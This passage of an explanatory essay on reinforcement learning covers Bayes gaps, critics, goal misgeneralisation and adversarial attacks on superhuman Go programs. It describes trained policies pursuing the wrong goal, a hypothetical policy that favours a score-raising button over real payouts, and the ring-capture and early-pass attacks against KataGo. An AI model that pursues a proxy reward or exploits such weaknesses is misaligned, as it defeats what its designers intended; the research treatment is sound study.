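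The policy can represent the best choice, so the loss of one point is a search loss. More games and updates would not remove it, but giving each action its own weight would. A larger network can therefore help here, even though the small one had enough capacity. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves convergence with shared weights under certain conditions on the descriptions. These results cover policies whose scores are linear in the weights and don't automatically extend to recurrent networks or transformers.

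### Crediting an early test

An action that gathers information pays off later, if at all, and many other things affect the total reward in the meantime. In the ten-pull game, the total after a test has a standard deviation of about 2.5 points. Even if we already know that playing safe earns 5.0 points, we need about 20 tests before testing's average advantage of 1.15 points is twice its standard error.

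Now suppose the ten pulls are followed by 1,000 steps that each add or remove one point at random, whatever the agent does. The advantage of testing is still 1.15, but the total score now has a standard deviation of about 32, so we need about 3,000 tests to detect it. An agent that tests in 1 per cent of games would have to play 300,000 games.

The simplest policy-gradient estimate multiplies the total reward of a game by the sum of the weight changes that would make each action in it more likely, so every action gets credit for the whole game's reward. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) shows that if the total reward is always between 0 and 1, the variance of this estimate is at most proportional to the number of steps. If rewards accumulate at every step, the standard bounds on the variance grow with the cube of the number of steps.

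Crediting each action only with later rewards removes some of the noise. *Smoothing Policies and Safe Policy Gradients* (2019) shows that the variance of such an estimate has a finite bound however long the game lasts, but the bound contains the factor 1/(1 − γ)³, which is 1,000 for a discount γ of 0.9 and a million for 0.99. Lowering the discount reduces the noise but can change which policy is best. Dropping earlier rewards also does nothing when the only reward comes at the end, as it often does in language-model training. GRPO gives every action in an attempt the same credit, so it can't distinguish the decision that mattered from the rest, as *GraphHCA* (2026) notes.

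More data reduces this kind of noise. *Scaling laws for single-agent reinforcement learning* (Hilton, Tang and Schulman, 2023) isolated the effect with a task in which an agent labels handwritten digits. Each reward depended only on the current label, but the algorithm also credited it to earlier labels, over horizons from 1 to 256 steps. Longer horizons mostly changed the multiplier, not the exponent, in the relation between training compute and the best model size. In this simple task, a longer horizon increased the compute needed for learning without much changing how learning improved with scale.

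### What a critic adds and what it distorts

PPO uses a critic, a network that predicts future reward, to judge actions before all their consequences are known. In the longer game above, a perfect critic would predict an average reward of zero for the 1,000 random steps. The algorithm could use this prediction in place of the actual rewards from those steps, so about 20 tests would be enough again.

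An inaccurate critic can make the policy learn the wrong behaviour. After a test that gives a reward, the remaining nine pulls are worth 9 to an agent that stays with the arm. Suppose the critic predicts only 5, perhaps because it learned from games in which the agent usually went back to the safe arm. Testing appears to be worth 0.3 · (1 + 5) + 0.7 · 4.5 = 4.95, which is less than the 5 from playing safe. The average update will discourage testing until the critic improves, however many games the agent plays.

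Larger batches therefore favour methods without a critic. Wei and colleagues measure how well an estimated update points in the right direction using the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for perfect alignment. For a batch of B games, it is approximately

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where ν measures the noise and c is the alignment that remains when the noise has averaged out. As an illustration, suppose a method with a critic has c = 0.8 and ν = 1,000, and a method without one has c = 1 and ν = 10,000. With 100 games per update, the critic gives the better direction, 0.24 against 0.10. The methods are equal at 15,000 games, and beyond that the method without a critic is better.

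Wei and colleagues tested this by comparing PPO with GRPO in more than 1,200 training runs, varying how heavily PPO relied on its critic. For two simulated control tasks, a pendulum and a running robot called HalfCheetah, they used a version of GRPO that doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The table shows the batch size from which GRPO stayed ahead of PPO, up to the largest tested, 65,536 games.

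| Task and number of steps | PPO with heavy use of critic | PPO with light use of critic |
|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | 256 | 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | 65,536 | Never; tied at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 16 | 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 4,096 | Never; PPO still ahead |
| HalfCheetah, 200 | Never; tied at 65,536 | Never; PPO still ahead |

GRPO needed more games to catch up when the task was longer. The pattern was similar when Wei and colleagues trained language models on mathematics problems, where GRPO overtook the critic-heavy version of PPO at batches of about 1,000. On longer tasks in a computer terminal, the methods tied only at 2,048 attempts per update, the largest batch tested. This comparison is weaker evidence because they ran each setting only once.

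Giving separate credit to each step without a critic can also mislead. If only one game in a group includes a test and the arm happens to give a reward, testing appears to be worth 5 points more than playing safe, when it is actually worth 1.15 more. *When Denser Credit Is Not Enough* (2026) finds that over-rewarding rare lucky actions makes training unstable for language-model agents. Its method reduces credit based on few samples. With a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this raised success rates over an earlier step-by-step method by 5.2 percentage points on household tasks and 7.3 on a shopping site. More attempts per situation would also reduce this error, but each one takes a lot of computation when tasks are long.

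### How errors in learned values grow

A critic often learns partly from its own predictions, which is called bootstrapping. It adjusts the value of a state towards the next reward plus the discounted value it predicts for the next state, without waiting for the game to end. This saves data, but errors in the critic's predictions can feed back into those predictions.

A problem with two states shows how this happens. The first state always leads to the second, and then the game ends. The learner estimates the first state's value as w and the second's as 2w, where w is a single learned weight. Every reward is zero, so the correct weight is zero.

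1. Suppose w starts at 1 and the discount is 0.99. The target for the first state is 0.99 · 2 = 1.98, which is higher than its current value of 1, so the update raises w.
2. Raising w also raises the predicted value of the second state, and with it the next target.
3. With a learning rate of 0.1, each update on the first state multiplies w by 1 + 0.1 · (1.98 − 1) = 1.098. After 100 updates, w is over 11,000.

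The growth requires three conditions together, which Sutton and Barto call the deadly triad in their reinforcement learning textbook. The first is bootstrapping, which means learning from the critic's own estimates. If the critic learned from the actual total of zero instead, each update would shrink w by a tenth. The second is function approximation, here the shared weight. If the two values had separate weights, changing the first value would not move the target. The third is off-policy data, in which states appear at different frequencies than under the policy being evaluated. In the example, the critic learns only from the first state. If it learned from both states as often as they occur, updates on the second would pull w down about four times as strongly as updates on the first push it up.

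Repeating the same updates makes the problem worse, and collecting more data doesn't help if the states still appear with the same wrong frequencies. A larger network might separate the two states, but nothing guarantees it. Many algorithms compute targets with an older copy of the network, which slows the feedback without removing its cause.

Q-learning introduces a different error by setting its target using the highest estimated value in the next state. Suppose ten actions are each worth exactly 4.9, and the estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each estimate is unbiased, but the highest of the ten averages about 6.4 because it tends to have a large positive error. An agent choosing between this state and a certain 5.0 would usually choose this state, even though it is worth only 4.9. Later updates then pass the inflated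 value back to earlier states.

With 100 times as much independent data per action, the standard deviation would fall to 0.1 and the average maximum to about 5.05. That would still favour the wrong choice, because the inflation of about 0.15 exceeds the true difference of 0.1. Double Q-learning reduces the inflation by selecting an action with one estimate and valuing it with another. If their errors are independent, the average in this example is the correct 4.9. More data can't remove errors that arise because the network can't fit the values, and the inflation grows with the number of actions because the maximum is taken over more errors.

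### Networks that stop learning

The data in reinforcement learning change as the policy improves, so the network has to keep revising what it learned. Its ability to do so can decline, which researchers call loss of plasticity. In *Loss of Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning*, Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) trained networks on a long series of tasks, each of which required telling two kinds of photograph apart. Accuracy fell from 89 per cent on an early task to 77 per cent on the 2,000th, about the level of a linear network. The later tasks were no harder, so the networks had become worse at learning.

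Longer training made these networks worse at learning. To prevent this, Dohare and colleagues propose continually resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random weights, which maintained performance over the whole series.

Early data can also have too much influence. Nikishin, Schwarzer and colleagues (2022), in *The Primacy Bias in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained an agent controlling a simulated four-legged robot very heavily on its first 100 steps of experience. It then failed to learn even after collecting hundreds of thousands of new steps. In another experiment, a newly initialised agent learned well from the data collected by an agent that had failed after too many updates per step, so the data were good enough and the problem was in the failed agent's network. Periodically resetting part or all of the network while keeping the stored data improved results on several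 benchmarks.

Larger networks don't reliably fix these problems, but they can help when the training method suits them. *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL* (Wang, Javali et al., 2025) reports that increasing network depth to as many as 1,024 layers raised performance on simulated goal-reaching tasks by a factor of 2 to 50. The agents learned to recognise which actions lead to which goals without a reward function, so a critic that bootstraps may not benefit in the same way.

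Hilton and colleagues also found that performance improved smoothly with model size and amount of experience in several video games, including a two-player version of Dota 2. They measured performance by the least compute needed to train the same kind of model to a given score. Steady progress on this measure doesn't show how much reward a better training method would have earned.

### Why repeated runs end at different policies

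Training runs with the same settings usually differ in their random seed, which determines the starting weights and the random choices during training. If training always found the best policy, the seed would not affect the final expected reward. It often does, as it did in the variBAD runs on the 25-square grid and the RL² runs on Norman and Clune's bandit.

Language models show a similar spread. Hu and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model five times on the same mathematics problem. After about 200 rounds, all five runs solved that problem every time. On a separate set of test problems, the success rate rose from about 0.02 to about 0.4, but the runs differed by about 0.1, so they had reached the same training score with different policies. Search loss on the training problem doesn't explain this difference, since every run solved it, and further training hardly changed the test scores.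 When Hu and colleagues sampled more answers per round on problems of moderate difficulty, the models learned faster but did no better on the test.

When different seeds lead to different expected rewards, running training several times and keeping the best policy can help. Mei and colleagues prove that this kind of approach can make near-optimal results highly likely, even for fast methods that sometimes commit to a wrong action. In the simplified ten-pull game, one run of the sampled natural gradient has a 41 per cent chance of never testing, but the chance that five independent runs all never test is only about 1 per cent. Comparing the runs' scores in the simulator can then identify a better one. More runs don't help if the same problem affects every seed, as it did in Norman and Clune's mazes.

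## Behaviour that high average reward does not settle

A policy that earns almost as much average reward as the Bayes-optimal one may still not behave as its designers want. They may want something other than the highest average reward, and a policy can behave seriously badly in some cases even when its average reward is close to optimal.

### Whether the highest average is the right aim

A Bayes-optimal policy maximises only the average total score. In the ten-pull game it tests the unknown arm, although in 70 per cent of games this earns 4.5 points instead of a guaranteed 5. Grau-Moya, Delétang and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Bayes-optimality*, argue that other attitudes to uncertainty can be better, especially where safety matters.

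One of these is aversion to risk, meaning uncertainty with known probabilities. In a simple version, the agent values a plan at

mean total + β · variance of the total

with β below zero. Testing first has a mean of 6.15 and a variance of about 6.35, while playing safe has a mean of 5 and no variance. An agent with β below about −0.18 therefore prefers playing safe throughout to testing first. It may still test later, when fewer pulls depend on the result, but with β below about −0.21 it never tests at all.

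The other is aversion to ambiguity, where the agent doesn't know the probabilities. The agent considers several possible priors and judges each plan by the prior under which that plan does worst. If the chance of a paying arm could be either 0.05 or 0.5, testing is worth 4.78 under the first prior and 7.25 under the second. The agent values testing at 4.78 and so chooses the safe option.

The standard reply is that such preferences belong in the objective. If the designer needs 5 points and has no use for more, the sum of the payouts was the wrong reward function. The right one caps the total at 5. Under it, playing safe scores 5 and testing averages 4.65, so the Bayes-optimal policy plays safe, as the designer wants.

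I find this reply convincing for risk. Anyone who values extra points less the more they already have can write that into the reward. The mean-and-variance formula can't always be rewritten this way, but it also leads to strange choices. With β at −0.2, a coin toss that gives 20 points or nothing scores 10 − 0.2 · 100 = −10, so an agent using the formula would turn it down even though it can't lose points.

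Ambiguity, where the probabilities themselves are unknown, is harder to account for. Giving the agent a prior over those probabilities does not reproduce how people tend to respond to ambiguity, which Grau-Moya and colleagues illustrate with an experiment by the economist Daniel Ellsberg. One box holds equal numbers of red and green marbles, and another holds an unknown mixture. People tend to prefer the known box whether red or green wins. No single prior explains both choices, because an agent that expects less than half the marbles in the unknown box to be red must expect more than half to be green.

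This shows that ambiguity aversion is a separate preference, but not that it is a wise one. Ambiguity aversion protects against a simulator that might be wrong, so it matters less here, where we assume the simulator is representative. Under that assumption, 0.3 is the correct chance of a paying arm, and the agent has no other prior to consider.

Designers can train either attitude into an agent by changing its experience, in effect making the simulator unrepresentative on purpose. In one method that Grau-Moya and colleagues propose, the training environment predicts the agent's plans. If it helps those plans succeed, the agent becomes risk-seeking.

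### How a small average gap can hide a large loss

Now suppose the designers do want the highest average. Let p be the chance that the trained policy reaches a particular history, and let L be the expected reward it loses from that point on, compared with the best possible play. Those losses contribute p · L to the Bayes gap, and mistakes elsewhere can only add to it. If the whole gap is g, then

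L ≤ g / p

This limits how bad the behaviour can be, but the limit is weak when p is small. Suppose a strange symbol appears on the screen in one ten-pull game out of 1,000. The symbol is unrelated to the arms, but the trained policy freezes whenever the symbol appears and collects nothing. It loses all 6.15 points in that game, but its average falls by only 0.00615, or 0.1 per cent.

The table shows what a gap of that size allows.

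| How often the failure occurs | Largest average loss per failure | Chance that 1,000 test games miss it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 game in 10 | 0.06 | Almost zero |
| 1 game in 100 | 0.62 | Less than 0.01% |
| 1 game in 1,000 | 6.15 | 37% |
| 1 game in 10,000 | 61.5 | 90% |

The last row applies only to games with more at stake than this one.

Even if the test includes a game with the symbol, the average won't reveal the problem, because one frozen game lowers an average over 1,000 games by only 0.006 points, while luck typically moves it by about 0.08. A person reading the individual totals would notice the frozen game's zero at once, since the Bayes-optimal policy never scores below 4.5.

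Training has the same difficulty, because a batch of 64 games has only a 6 per cent chance of containing the symbol.

### Histories that never occur

When p is zero, expected reward places no limit on L. In the ten-pull game, a policy that always tests on the first pull never produces a history of five safe pulls. Suppose a person makes five safe pulls and then hands over the controls. The best plan is then to test, which is worth 2.9 over the remaining five pulls, against 2.5 for playing safe. But a policy that would keep playing safe here can still be Bayes-optimal for the full game, because it never reaches that history on its own.

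Some histories are impossible under every task. If the untested arm gave a reward of 1 and then 0, neither of the two possible tasks could have produced those rewards. Bayes' rule would divide zero by zero, so even an exact Bayesian agent would have no belief to act on.

Often, many different policies are Bayes-optimal, because they differ only in ways that don't affect their average reward. Which one training produces depends on the network, its starting weights and the order of its experience.

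### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

An agent in an unfamiliar situation may get stuck, or it may keep its skills and use them to pursue something other than its training reward. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) studies the second failure. It defines a policy as misgeneralising if the policy earns little reward in the new environment and its actions fit a goal-seeking agent better than an arbitrary fixed rule. The "goal" is a description of behaviour, so the network need not plan or contain an explicit goal.

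Langosco and colleagues' main example is CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts at the left of a level, dodges enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level.

Too little training doesn't explain this failure. *CoinRun* (2023), a later study of it, trained its standard agent on 100,000 levels for 200 million steps. More levels of the same kind can't help, because running right collects the coin in all of them.

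Langosco and colleagues compared the critic's value predictions for 950 images and found that being at the end of a level raised the predicted value, while the presence of a coin made no clear difference. When they let the agent pass through the end wall, the critic gave the highest value to standing beside the wall, but the agent kept running right in all 114 cases where it reached the wall. Training with one reward function had produced a policy and a critic that favoured different behaviour, and neither had learned that the coin mattered.

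In a maze experiment, an agent learned to reach a yellow line. Given a choice between a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Pursuing yellow things and pursuing lines would have earned the same reward in training, so the preference for yellow came from something about the network or its training.

In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) looked for patterns in such choices. They trained 108 agents to find objects of a given colour and shape in small mazes. Twelve agents had one target throughout, and the others moved to a second training stage halfway through. Brown and Young then offered every agent all 276 pairs from a set of 24 objects, with 100 mazes for each pair.

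The agents' choices were largely predictable. Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent, like a chess rating, and these scores correctly predicted the more frequent choice in about 90 per cent of the pairs they had held back. Shape usually mattered more than colour, the opposite of the result with the yellow gem. Preferences from the first stage persisted after the second, even for features that no longer earned reward.

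Two agents with the same final task and similar scores can behave differently in other situations because of what they learned earlier. Brown and Young could predict much of this variation from the sequence of training tasks, using a simple model with a few variables. Behaviour that the reward does not determine may therefore still be predictable.

None of these experiments shows a Bayes gap under a representative simulator. If the coin is also always on the right in deployment, running right is as good as looking for the coin, and if it isn't, the simulator was unrepresentative. Training in these cases did not distinguish the two goals, and no improvement in the training algorithm would have supplied the missing information.

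### When training can tell the goals apart

Cases where some training levels separate the two goals are more relevant. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in 2 per cent of training levels greatly reduced the failure. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that spreading the coins over the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the agent to find them anywhere.

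Other games need more variety in training. Langosco and colleagues trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in the top right corner of a maze, then gradually enlarged the area where the cheese could be. The mouse kept using the corner as a guide until the area was quite large, even though by then the cheese was often elsewhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) turns the g/p argument into a theorem about goals. It calls a level *distinguishing* if an agent can pursue the wrong goal perfectly there and still lose more than C points of true reward. If total rewards lie between 0 and 1 and a share α of training levels is distinguishing, a policy that always pursues the wrong goal has an average loss of at most α, because it loses at most 1 on each distinguishing level and nothing on the others.

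Training that stops within ε of the best average can stop at this policy if α is no larger than ε. In a new setting where a share β of levels is distinguishing, some such policy loses more than βC on average. With α = 0.01, β = 1 and C = 0.9, a loss of at most 0.01 in training becomes a loss of more than 0.9 in the new setting. The theorem shows that this can happen, but it doesn't estimate how often it does.

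Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran experiments in three maze games, with new levels throughout training. In two of the games, agents given ordinary training learned the wrong goal until about 10 per cent of levels distinguished it from the right one. In the third, 1 per cent was enough. The agents could see the whole level and earned the correct reward. Agents trained only on distinguishing levels learned the right goal. The failures at low percentages are therefore mainly search losses, and they are small on the training distribution.

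One remedy is to train the policy on levels where its regret, the gap between its score and the best possible score, is largest. An adversary searches for these levels. A policy that goes to the corner and ignores the cheese scores badly whenever the cheese is elsewhere, so such levels soon become common in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that, if the agent can see which level it faces, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible also has an average score within ε of the best possible under any mixture of levels.

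In practice the method usually helped. The strongest version, which could edit levels and calculate the best possible score exactly, learned the right goal at every nonzero share of distinguishing levels tested, down to one in 100,000. When the method had to estimate the best score from past attempts, it did worse than ordinary training in a game with keys and chests. High scores on the distinguishing levels were hard to reach by chance, so the adversary underestimated how far the policy fell short of the best possible score there.

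Minimising worst-case regret can also lower the average reward when the task is hidden. In the ten-pull game, the worst-case regret is 5 points for never testing and 0.5 for always testing. Testing in 10 games out of 11 and playing safe in the other gives the lowest worst-case regret, about 0.45. This policy averages 6.05 points per game, 0.10 below the highest achievable average.

### Learned stand-ins for the reward

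The agents in the ten-pull game see each payout, but many agents receive no reward at all once they are in use. A language model that answers a question doesn't get a score before the next one. Jan Leike, an AI alignment researcher, builds his account of inner alignment on this case in *What is inner alignment?*

One proposed variant of RL², the recurrent design that learns within each new task, removes the reward from the policy's inputs. The training algorithm still calculates the total reward at the end and uses it to adjust the weights. To do well, the policy has to infer from its observations which outcomes are good.

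In Leike's simplest example, each pull of a bandit's arm produces a list of numbers o, and the hidden reward is a fixed function f(o). The policy has to learn an approximation of f and use it to compare the arms. If the numbers in deployment fall outside the training range, the approximation may be wrong, and the policy will then efficiently find the wrong arm and keep pulling it. Leike calls this inner misalignment, meaning that the reward function implicit in the policy no longer matches the intended one.

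He gives a similar example with language. A model that has learned to play new board games from written rules may misunderstand how to win when players describe their rules in an unfamiliar way. It may then plan very well for the wrong result.

Leike's remedy is to keep training on the new tasks. This requires a reward function that designers can trust on those tasks, a way to detect that the tasks have changed, and safe exploration in the meantime. With a representative simulator the tasks don't change, so only rare tasks remain a concern. The stand-in must be accurate wherever errors would noticeably lower the average reward, and the g/p limit applies everywhere else.

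Researchers disagree about how far trained policies pursue reward. Leike argues that a policy in his setting can do well only if it represents the training reward in some form. This argument is most persuasive when the tasks are so varied that no simpler rule would work. Langosco and colleagues emphasise that optimising a policy for a reward doesn't guarantee that the policy will pursue it. They compare this with evolution, which favoured people who left more descendants but produced people who care about food and love. They also cite Singh and colleagues (2010), who found that an agent with limited experience or computation often gets more of the true reward if it trains on a substitute.

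The ten-pull game supports the second view for simple tasks. "Try the arm once and keep it if it pays" earns the maximum, and an agent can follow it without any general wish for reward. To find out what a policy pursues, we would need a test such as a button that raises the score on the screen without paying anything out. A policy that pursued the displayed score would press it, and one that pursued payouts wouldn't. If no training game has such a button, the two policies earn the same reward, and we can't tell from average reward which one we have.

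### Attacks on superhuman Go programs

Go seems to offer ideal conditions for training because a program can simulate the rules exactly and the reward is whether it wins. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program at the time of the research described here, learned by playing against itself and became far stronger than any professional.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo. The attacker played against a fixed copy of KataGo and could query its network on any position, but could not see the weights. The first attacker won 99.9 per cent of games against KataGo playing without search. It did so by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead. Wang and colleagues then blocked this strategy with a fixed rule and trained a new attacker.

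The new attacker led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captured all of it. KataGo usually estimated its chance of winning at above 99 per cent until shortly before the capture, often until the move before. The attacker was otherwise a poor player and lost to human amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from the game records and used it, without computer help, to win over 90 per cent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot online.

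KataGo's developer responded by starting 0.08 per cent of its self-play games from positions with such rings. The original attack stopped working, but Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further and it began to win again. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues attacked newer versions of KataGo and two defences of their own. For the first defence, they trained KataGo for nine rounds in which the attacker and defender took turns to improve. For the second, they trained a new program from scratch with a transformer, in case KataGo's type of network was causing the weakness.

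The table shows the results of ring-based attacks. The third column is the number of continuations the defender simulated per move, a measure of how much it searched.

| Defender | Attacker | Defender's search | Attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022 | Original | 10 million | 72% |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on rings | Original with further training | 4,096 | 47% |
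| KataGo, December 2023 | New | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Same | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | New, with larger rings | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Final attacker | 65,536 | 42% |
| New transformer program | Original with further training | 65,536 | 78% |

The 27 per cent figure comes from *Beyond the Board*, an article about the same project. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table doesn't rank the defences.

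Searching more before each move helped KataGo, but it still lost most games when it searched 10 million continuations, which took over an hour per move. The defences also made attacks harder to find. After the nine rounds, an attacker trained from an earlier starting point won 81 per cent of games when the defender searched 512 continuations, but only 4 per cent when it searched 4,096. However, no defence stopped every new attack, and training an attacker took a fraction of the computing used for the defender. The newest KataGo network tested dates from May 2024, so these results don't show how easily an attacker could beat today's versions.

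One of the new attacks, which used no ring, won 91 per cent of games against the December 2023 network at 512 continuations. It got KataGo to give away two stones. KataGo expected to capture a stone in return, but a rule against repeating earlier positions forbade it. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer explains that the exact form of this rule almost never affects the best move. When he changed the rule, the network's predictions in these positions stayed the same, so it had apparently learned to ignore the rule, as we would expect from the g/p argument when a rule hardly ever matters.

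### Whether self-play is a representative simulator

KataGo's simulator reproduced the board and rules exactly, but the opponent is also part of the task. In self-play the opponent is a copy of the program, and copies of KataGo hardly ever form large rings. The developer thinks this left the network with too little data to learn the many kinds of ring, even ones that people find simple. The attacker made large rings common, and *Adversarial policies in Go*, the website that accompanies the research, describes a game in which the attacker spent more than 100 moves surrounding KataGo's stones.

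Suppose rings appear in one self-play game out of 10,000 and KataGo misplays all of them. Correcting this would hardly change its results against ordinary opponents, but it would change almost every result against an attacker that can produce a ring in nearly every game.

Self-play is therefore not representative of games against such an attacker. Adding today's attackers to the training games doesn't fully solve the problem, because tomorrow's attackers will train against the improved program. A representative simulator needs a fixed task distribution, but here the tasks depend on the policy. In the nine rounds of training, each defender learned to beat the attackers it had met, but Tseng and colleagues still found new ones.

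Self-play has another justification that doesn't depend on representative opponents. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, an equilibrium strategy guarantees at least a certain average result against any opponent. Wang and colleagues note that idealised forms of self-play provably reach such a strategy. KataGo beats professionals, but it had not reached an equilibrium strategy, because it loses most of its games to an attacker that amateurs can beat, and an equilibrium strategy would not lose most of its games to anyone. Tseng and colleagues suspect that playing only against an equally strong copy discourages exploration. The transformer had the same weakness, so the type of network is a less likely cause.

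Rarity can't be the whole explanation either. By 2024 KataGo had trained on many positions with rings, and the program from the nine rounds had played 18 per cent of its training games against attackers. Both learned to handle the rings they had seen but did not learn a general rule that covered slightly different ones, even though people find that rule easy.

### When rare failures stay rare

The points above concern conditions that the assumptions exclude. If the simulator is representative, a failure that occurs in one simulated game out of 1,000 also occurs in one real game out of 1,000, and the average already includes the reward lost. A strange mistake is therefore not necessarily evidence of a large Bayes gap.

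High average reward is a good guide to performance when nothing selects tasks to exploit the policy's weaknesses. Fog, for example, doesn't become more common because a robot handles it badly. But after Wang and colleagues published their attack on Go programs, other people used it to beat several leading ones, so a weakness that had almost never mattered began to cause losses. The same could happen to any system that people have a reason to defeat.

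The policy must also not change which tasks come later. Leike gives the example of a board-game program whose toxic language drives away some of its users. Those who remain may prefer different games, which the program may play less well. In that case, the simulator's mix of games would be wrong even if it simulated each game perfectly.

If the reward counts the full damage from a rare disaster, a policy that fails to avoid it can have a large Bayes gap, as with the earlier penalty of 10,000 points in one game out of 1,000. A small gap under such a reward therefore rules out many rare disasters, as long as someone measures the gap accurately enough. If the score records only wins and losses, even the worst failure counts the same as any other lost game.

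Finally, average reward does not depend on whether failures happen together. Suppose a million copies of a policy each play one game a day. If each copy fails independently in one game out of 1,000, about 1,000 fail every day. If they all fail in response to the same event, which happens on one day in 1,000, the average is the same but all million fail at once. A designer who could cope with 1,000 failures a day might not survive a million at once. To train against simultaneous failures, the designer would need a reward function that scores all the copies together.

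## Measuring the gap and finding its cause

To measure a Bayes gap, we need the expected rewards of the trained policy and the Bayes-optimal policy. We can estimate the trained policy's reward by running it many times in the simulator, but the Bayes-optimal reward is harder to obtain. We can calculate it exactly on small problems, while on larger ones we can usually only place it between two bounds.

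### Exact values on small problems

Solving the Bellman equation backwards (dynamic programming) gave 6.15 for the ten-pull game. The method also works on larger games, such as a bandit with five arms and 50 pulls, where each arm pays 1 with an unknown probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Over the 50 decisions, an agent could face about 63 billion combinations of success and failure counts. But the arms start out alike, so swapping the counts of two arms doesn't change the value, and only a little over half a billion distinct cases remain. A computer can work through these one pull at a time, storing only the values for the next pull. If payouts vary continuously, the belief includes each arm's average payout, which has to be rounded to a grid, so the calculation is only approximate.

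The trained policy's score is noisy, but playing the Bayes-optimal policy on the same tasks removes much of the noise from the comparison. Suppose a trained policy makes one safe pull before testing, so it averages 6.0 against the Bayes-optimal 6.15, a Bayes gap of 0.15. If we play only the trained policy and subtract its average from 6.15, we need about 930 games for the gap to be twice its standard error. If we play both policies in each game and average the differences, we need about a hundredth as many games for the same precision. The two policies earn the same total when the arm is a dud and differ by half a point when it pays, so subtracting one total from the other removes most of the variation between games.

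Comparing the two policies' actions is not a substitute for comparing their returns, because policies can choose different actions and earn almost the same return, as in Mikulik and colleagues' bandit tasks and the tests of posterior sampling.

### Bounds on larger problems

When nobody can calculate J(π\*), we can still trap it. No policy that sees only the history can beat the informed optimum U, and the Bayes-optimal policy earns at least as much as any strong heuristic, whose reward we call L. So

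L − J(π) ≤ Bayes gap of π ≤ U − J(π)

Suppose a trained policy averages 5.5 in the ten-pull game. Posterior sampling averages 5.82 and the informed optimum is 6.5, so the Bayes gap must lie between 0.32 and 1.0. The true gap is 0.65. If the trained policy beats every available heuristic, the lower bound is negative, which is no help because the gap can't be.

Many studies report only the distance to the informed optimum, which can make a Bayes-optimal agent look poor. For example, suppose an agent has two pulls on a two-armed bandit, where each arm gives a reward of 1 with an unknown probability drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. The best an uninformed agent can do is stay after a success and switch after a failure, for an average total reward of 1.083. An agent that knows which arm is better averages 1.333, so the Bayes-optimal agent would show an "optimality gap" of 19 per cent.

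We can tighten the upper bound by telling the imaginary agent the task later. An agent told the task after k pulls can ignore that information, so its best expected reward is at least the Bayes-optimal one. In the ten-pull game, an agent that will learn the task after its first pull does best to make that pull a safe one. Its expected reward is then 0.5 + 0.3 · 9 + 0.7 · 4.5 = 6.35.

| When the agent learns which task it faces | Upper bound |
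|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 6.50 |
| After the first pull | 6.35 |
| After the second pull | 6.20 |
| After the third pull | 6.15 |

Waiting for three pulls loses more reward than testing at once, so the last bound is exact. Calculating such a bound requires planning over beliefs for only k steps, then solving each known task. In harder problems, the bound may be useful only when k is large.

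In *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026) score agents on a scale where a fixed default policy gets 0 and the best policy with full information gets 1. They note that an agent with partial information may be unable to reach 1. An agent that scores 0.8 could therefore have a Bayes gap as large as 0.2, or none at all.

### Changing one thing at a time

Once we know there is a gap, we can change one part of the training and see whether the reward rises. The table shows what to expect in the ten-pull game for each of four faults, if nothing else goes wrong. Scores are averages over new games.

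| Fault | As trained | Supply the belief | Add memory | Remove the discount | Train on fresh tasks | Start training at the optimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 5.0 | 6.15 | 6.15 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Impossible |
| Discount factor of 0.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 6.15 | 5.0 | Falls to 5.0 |
| Memorised labels | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 6.15 | Falls |
| Training never discovered testing | 5.0 | May stay at 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 | Stays at 6.15 |

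Real results are rarely this clean, because most changes affect more than one of the four losses.

If the policy is given the exact belief about the task at every step, it no longer has to summarise the history itself. If its reward then rises, its own summary was poor, but this test doesn't show whether the network lacked memory or training failed to make use of it. If the reward stays low, the problem is how the agent gathers information or acts on it. Zintgraf and colleagues' running robot, for example, failed even with the exact belief. The designer has to supply the belief rather than the identity of the task, because an agent that already knows which arm of a bandit is better has no reason to test them.

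If enlarging the network raises reward, that suggests a representation loss, but larger networks can also be easier to train. To tell these apart, we can train the original network to copy the larger one's actions. If the copy earns the higher reward, the original network could represent that policy, so its earlier failure was not a representation loss. If copying fails, the cause remains unclear, because the copy may have been poorly trained.

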